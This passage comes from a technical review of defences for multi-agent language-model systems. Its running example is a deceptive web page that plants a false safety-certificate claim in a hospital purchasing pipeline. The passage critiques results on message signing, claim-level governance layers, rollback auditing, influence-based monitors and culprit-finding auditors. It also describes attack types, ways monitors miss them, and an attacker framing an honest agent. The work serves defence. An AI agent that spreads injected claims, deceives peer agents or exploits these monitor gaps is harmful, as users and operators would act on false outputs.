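|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The fall from 31% to 2.8% is hard to explain, because a signature proves who sent a message but the sender may have been misled. The hospital's reader would validly sign its notes on the Nordal, since it did write them.

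Paul and Nandy tested four kinds of malicious message between agents. In one, a compromised agent puts instructions in its ordinary output, which succeeded 36% of the time without the defences. If signing stopped the other three kinds completely but not this one, the average success rate would be 9%. Paul and Nandy say that signing stops this kind too, but they don't claim that it stops overlong messages, which succeeded 28% of the time and would alone keep the average at 7%. Perhaps the test inserted forged messages into the channel, which a signature would catch, instead of letting a misled agent write them.

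The test is also small. With fifty malicious texts for each kind of attack, there were 200 attempts through messages between agents. Since 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, not a whole number, Paul and Nandy must have counted the defended runs in some other way. They report an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but weighting the last row by the number of attack types gives 3.2%. They rewrote failed texts to get past the warnings in the agents' prompts, but don't describe doing the same against the new defences.

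The sanitising result for tool outputs, a fall from 43% to 9.5%, is more plausible because the classifier looks for exactly what most of those attacks contain. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. But the table shows no effect on messages between agents, even though the sanitiser also checks those and its length limit should stop overlong ones. A false statement about a certificate would probably pass, because it contains no instruction and is of normal length.

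Signing takes 3 milliseconds per message and sanitising 12. Over 15 messages that comes to 225 milliseconds, or 4.7% of a 4.8-second run.

A provenance record could still help when several agents seem to agree but are repeating one source. In the hospital example, it would show that the summary, the comparison and the draft all depend on the reader's notes, so a system could count them as one source.

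### Using these signals in front of a committee

None of these papers tests its signal as the first stage of an escalation pipeline. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and the detector from Pan and colleagues cut off the agents they flag, while CASPIAN and the curvature method raise alarms. Paul and Nandy combine several defences, but none sends doubtful messages to stronger auditors. The BlindGuard paper comes closest, proposing its method as a complementary layer within a wider defence. The linear probes that Anthropic and Google researchers tested did work as first stages, but they guarded single models.

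The published error rates are also for a stricter threshold than a first tier needs. At 5% false alarms, CASPIAN misses 21% of attacks, so a committee that caught 90% of the attacks it flagged would catch only 71% of all attacks. A looser threshold would catch more, but the papers don't give miss rates at, say, 20% false alarms.

An alarm about a whole run or a whole agent also does not show which messages the committee should read. Sending all of them would lose much of the saving, but sending only the latest could leave out the message that started the cascade.

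These signals might work best alongside a language-model sentry. They could catch a calm, plausible sentence that gets past the sentry but changes the pattern of influence, and the sentry could flag an injected order that leaves the pattern unchanged. Nobody seems to have measured how often both miss the same attacks.

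## What happens after a message is flagged: blocking, rollback and finding the source

If an auditor flags the false claim about the Nordal 300 but the analyst receives the summary anyway, the hospital still buys the wrong refrigerator. Xie and colleagues tested this kind of defence by building a system that checks the claims in every message between agents, then switching off the part that blocks or returns what fails the check. Only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim in the final output, compared with 2.2% with no defence. A run still used about 35,000 tokens, nearly five times as many as in the undefended system.

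### Checking single claims instead of whole messages

The complete defence, which Xie and colleagues call a governance layer, intercepts each message before it reaches the receiver. It leaves the topology unchanged, because developers often can't rewire a finished framework without changing what the agents' roles mean. A language model, GPT-4o-mini in the tests, splits the message into claims that can each be true or false on their own.

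The layer keeps a record of the claims it has confirmed, with their sources and the links between them, and treats every new claim as untrusted. A small classifier compares each new claim with this record. If the claim follows from the record, the layer marks it green and lets it through. If it contradicts the record, the layer marks it red and blocks it. Any other claim is yellow, meaning uncertain, and what happens to it depends on the mode.

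| Mode | What the layer does with an uncertain claim | The claim about the Nordal's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Forwards it with a warning and keeps it out of the confirmed record | Travels down the chain with a warning |
| Balanced | Verifies it if the sender summarises, combines or decides; otherwise as in Speed | Leaves the reader with a warning, then faces a check at the summariser |
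| Strict | Verifies it in every case | Faces a check as soon as the reader sends its notes |

To verify a claim, the layer searches for outside evidence and uses a language model to judge the claim. It adds true claims to the record, marks false ones red, and passes on unresolved ones with a warning. In the tests, the evidence came from a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built themselves. The hospital would need a comparable source for safety certificates.

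If a message contains even one red claim, the layer returns the whole message to the sender with the rejected claim, the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer removes any claims still red and forwards those still uncertain with a stronger warning, so one agent can't stall the run forever.

The governance layer applies its tiers to individual claims. It needs the more intensive check only for a doubtful claim, whereas a MAS-Shield sentry sends the whole message to the committee if one sentence is doubtful. But Xie and colleagues note that most claims in real logs neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The lightweight first tier therefore settles few claims, which probably explains much of Strict's overhead.

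The first tier can also mark an unsupported claim green. Xie and colleagues tested several classifiers on claims from real runs, and the percentages they report fit a set of 52 claims, 44 of them unsupported. The small classifier marked one of the 44 green, GPT-4o-mini marked nine, and a larger version of the small classifier marked none. The larger version was also faster in this test, but they used the small one because their local computing power was limited.

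### Uninfected results and usable results

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on a chain (MetaGPT), a star (LangGraph) and a fully connected group (AutoGen). They injected false claims, either stated plainly or with an appeal to authority or urgency. A run counts as uninfected if the final product doesn't contain the false claim, and as a safe completion if the product is also usable.

| Defence | Uninfected | Safe completions | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
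|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Governance layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Governance layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Governance layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| AGrail (adapted) | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

The AGrail row shows why both measures are necessary. Xie and colleagues adapted this guardrail to check each message and replace unsafe ones with a placeholder. Its 79% uninfected rate includes runs that delivered nothing useful. When the attack on AutoGen appealed to authority, 89% of AGrail's 120 runs were uninfected, but none produced a usable result. Even against plain claims, which AutoGen's agents nearly always rejected anyway, only 8% of AGrail's runs were usable, compared with 97% for self-reflection.

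AGrail wasn't designed for this job, so the comparison is better evidence about replacing whole messages than about AGrail itself. The control-flow guard has a different weakness. It checks whether one agent may hand over to another but doesn't check whether the message is true.

The token figures make defences that often fail look more efficient than they are, because they average only over runs that ended in a safe completion. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, dividing each figure by the defence's success rate gives the average number of tokens needed per safe completion. Speed needs about 24,000, self-reflection 40,000 and AGrail 180,000.

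The paper's abstract states that the layer prevents infection in at least 89% of runs across its modes, but this is true only of averages that include the plain claims, which are easy to stop. Without those claims, Speed, Balanced and Strict kept about 86%, 90% and 93% of runs uninfected. LangGraph did worst, with only 58.3% of its runs withstanding the appeal to authority in Speed mode. Against the appeal to urgency, 76.7% of runs stayed uninfected in all three modes, so verifying more claims made no difference there.

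Balanced fell clearly between Speed and Strict in token use only on MetaGPT. On AutoGen it used almost the same number of tokens as Speed, and on LangGraph almost as many as Strict. This is presumably because no agent in AutoGen's fully connected group counted as a hub, while most uncertain claims in LangGraph's star came from the hub.

Speed never verifies an uncertain claim, so it is hard to tell why it works as well as it does. The warnings may have made the agents cautious, or the injected claims may often have contradicted something already in the record. If the second explanation is right, Speed would do little for the hospital, whose record contains nothing about the Nordal's certificate.

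Verification can also go wrong. On the general-knowledge questions, Speed kept 92.8% of runs uninfected and Strict only 89.4%, although on data analysis Strict kept 98.9% uninfected and Speed 83.1%. If the verifier accepts a false claim, the record will support that claim whenever a later message repeats it. Because every defended run contained an injected claim, the tests don't show how often the layer rejects true claims in ordinary work.

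### What the layer loses without each part

Xie and colleagues also removed the other parts of the layer one at a time, in Strict mode.

| Version | Uninfected | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,700 |
| Without checking the claims | 14.4% | 14,700 |
| Without blocking or returning messages | 3.1% | 35,000 |
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,400 |

The table has no row for the complete layer. Undefended teams stayed uninfected in only 2.2% of runs, so the test seems to have left out the plain claims. The fairest comparison is therefore Strict's 93% on the other two attacks. Compared with that figure, judging whole messages instead of single claims more than halved the success rate.

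The 40% result has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, as does any yes-or-no outcome that occurs 40% of the time. Xie and colleagues call the result highly variable because of this standard deviation, but it is not a sign of instability.

The layer seems to work mainly by preventing agents from adopting the claim. When Xie and colleagues fitted their propagation model to defended runs, the transmission probability fell sharply. The recovery rate, which they had designed the layer to raise, fell to zero, but this rate is hard to estimate when few agents adopt the claim.

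### Redoing the work that depended on a bad message

Blocking a flagged message is enough if no agent has used it yet. BRA-Audit audits only some outputs, so several agents may already have built on a false claim when an auditor finds it. The system then has to roll back. It stops the flow of information from the affected region, discards the work that depends on that information, and runs and audits that part again before the task continues.

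Wang and colleagues measured how many tokens auditing and rollback each used on the BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) puzzles, in thousands per puzzle. The "everything else" column is the total minus these two.

| Share of points audited | Audits | Rollback | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 2.84 | 3.32 | 6.90 |
| 0.4 | 2.09 | 1.81 | 4.28 | 8.18 |
| 0.6 | 3.91 | 1.35 | 4.31 | 9.57 |
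| 1.0 | 5.57 | 0.94 | 4.80 | 11.31 |

At the lowest audit share, rollback used nearly four times as many tokens as the audits. With full auditing, it used about a sixth as many. Over the whole range, each additional 1,000 tokens of auditing saved about 390 tokens of rollback, so more auditing never saved as many tokens as it used on the puzzles.

On the research task, where each step takes more work to redo, extra auditing came closer to saving as many tokens as it used: 1,000 more tokens of auditing saved about 840 tokens of rollback. Total token use still rose, mostly because use outside auditing and rollback grew from about 17,800 to 30,000 tokens. It is unclear why this grew so much.

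At a share of 0.4, random audit points led to slightly less rollback than well-placed ones on both tasks, although Wang and colleagues present good placement as a way to keep rollback small. Well-placed points may catch more faults and so trigger more rollbacks, which would fit their higher scores.

Running the same steps again helps only if something has changed. If the hospital's reader opens the same web page with the same prompt, it will probably write the same notes. The system would have to exclude the page, tell the reader what was wrong, or give the job to another agent. The governance layer tells an agent what was wrong when it returns a message with the conflicting evidence. BRA-Audit's main pseudocode only has the system execute and audit the region again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

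Rollback also can't undo actions outside the system. It can discard a draft report, but if an agent has already ordered a refrigerator, somebody has to cancel the order. Token counts therefore understate the importance of auditing before such actions.

### Tracing a fault in both directions

Suppose an auditor flags a claim from the hospital's summariser. The summariser may have invented the claim or copied it from the reader, and the analyst may already have used it. The system therefore has to trace where the claim came from and what it has affected.

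In the current version of MAS-Shield, Wang and colleagues describe a search back through earlier agents' outputs. It begins only after a selected agent fails its audit, so it adds no work to harmless runs.

The pseudocode has a step with nearly the same name, "Retrospective Tracing", but it marks for another audit the agents that receive the flagged agent's output. It then blocks the output and isolates the flagged agent without checking the agents upstream. In the hospital's chain, auditors would check the reader under the text's description but the analyst under the pseudocode.

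A good defence would search both upstream and downstream of the flagged message. Without the upstream search, the reader agent could send the false claim again, and the analyst agent could keep a conclusion based on that claim if nothing searched downstream. None of the MAS-Shield experiments tests the trace-back separately, so its contribution to the high accuracy under attack is unknown.

### Finding the agent responsible

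CASPIAN raises an alarm when the pattern of influence between agents changes, and it also tries to explain the cascade. Venkatesh and colleagues identify three roles. The origin is where the abnormal influence first enters the system, the amplifier reinforces it the most, and the bridge spreads it to other parts of the network. CASPIAN also reconstructs the main routes of the spread from influence scores it has already stored, so an operator can intervene while the cascade is still spreading, without replaying the run.

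Each role suggests a different response. An operator might inspect what the origin has read, hold back the bridge's messages and redo the amplifier's work. But an agent can have any of these roles without being at fault. In the hospital example, the origin is the reader, which did its job correctly but was given a deceptive page. The page can't appear in the result because CASPIAN measures influence only between agents.

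Finding the source is harder when the agents belong to different organisations and no manager sees the whole task. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to an agent of its choice. Every agent signs its message and includes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the previous message, so altering, removing or reordering an honest agent's steps leaves evidence.

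After the task, an auditor first checks the signatures and hashes. If they are valid, a language model reads a summary of what each agent received, did, produced and passed on. The model is told to assume that an attack has happened and to name the agent responsible.

Laws and colleagues tested thirteen attacks on teams of four agents, each of which held part of the information needed for an answer. The agents the auditor blamed included the malicious one in 98% of cases. Precision was lower, at 83%, because four attacks broke the link between two messages. When a receiver rejects a message as invalid, the auditor can't determine whether the sender damaged it or the receiver falsely rejected it, so it blames both. In these four attacks, one of the two was always innocent.

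The auditor was least accurate on the attack most like the hospital's, in which the malicious agent passed on a falsified intermediate result. It named the right agent 83% of the time. When the attacker instead persuaded an honest agent to deliver the wrong answer, accuracy was 99%, which suggests that the auditor doesn't simply blame whoever spoke last. On seven representative attacks, the auditor found the right agent 96% of the time with the prompt written for attackers, compared with 64% with a prompt written for ordinary failures.

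### When the blamed agent is innocent

An auditor that must name a culprit will do so even when there was no attack. The teams running on GPT got 9% of the tasks wrong without any attacker. If attackers ruined another 1% and users called the auditor after every wrong answer, nine in ten calls would concern an ordinary mistake, and each would still end with an accusation. Laws and colleagues' 98% success rate therefore applies only once someone has established that an attack took place, which is often harder than finding the culprit.

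They suggest that reputation could resolve cases in which the auditor blames two agents, because an innocent agent will have a clean record with its other partners. Whether this works depends on the topology. The hospital's editor receives messages only from the writer. If a malicious writer sent valid messages to everyone else and damaged only those to the editor, all of the editor's links would look bad, but only some of the writer's would.

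Isolating an innocent agent can do as much damage as the attack. If MAS-Shield audited all five messages in the hospital's chain, followed its pseudocode and raised false alarms at its average rate of 2.6%, about 12% of harmless runs would lose an honest agent ($1-0.974^5$). The agents after it in the chain would then wait for a message that never arrives. An attacker who knows this could write something that makes an honest agent look compromised, instead of planting a false claim.

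Removing individual claims is a milder response, since the agent keeps its role and the rest of its message gets through. The governance layer's usable results suggest that this is often enough when the agent is misled rather than malicious. But an agent that an attacker permanently controls can try a new claim after every rejection, so at some point isolating it takes less work than checking it. For the hospital's reader agent, blocking the web page and restarting the agent with an empty context would probably be enough, since nothing is wrong with the agent itself.
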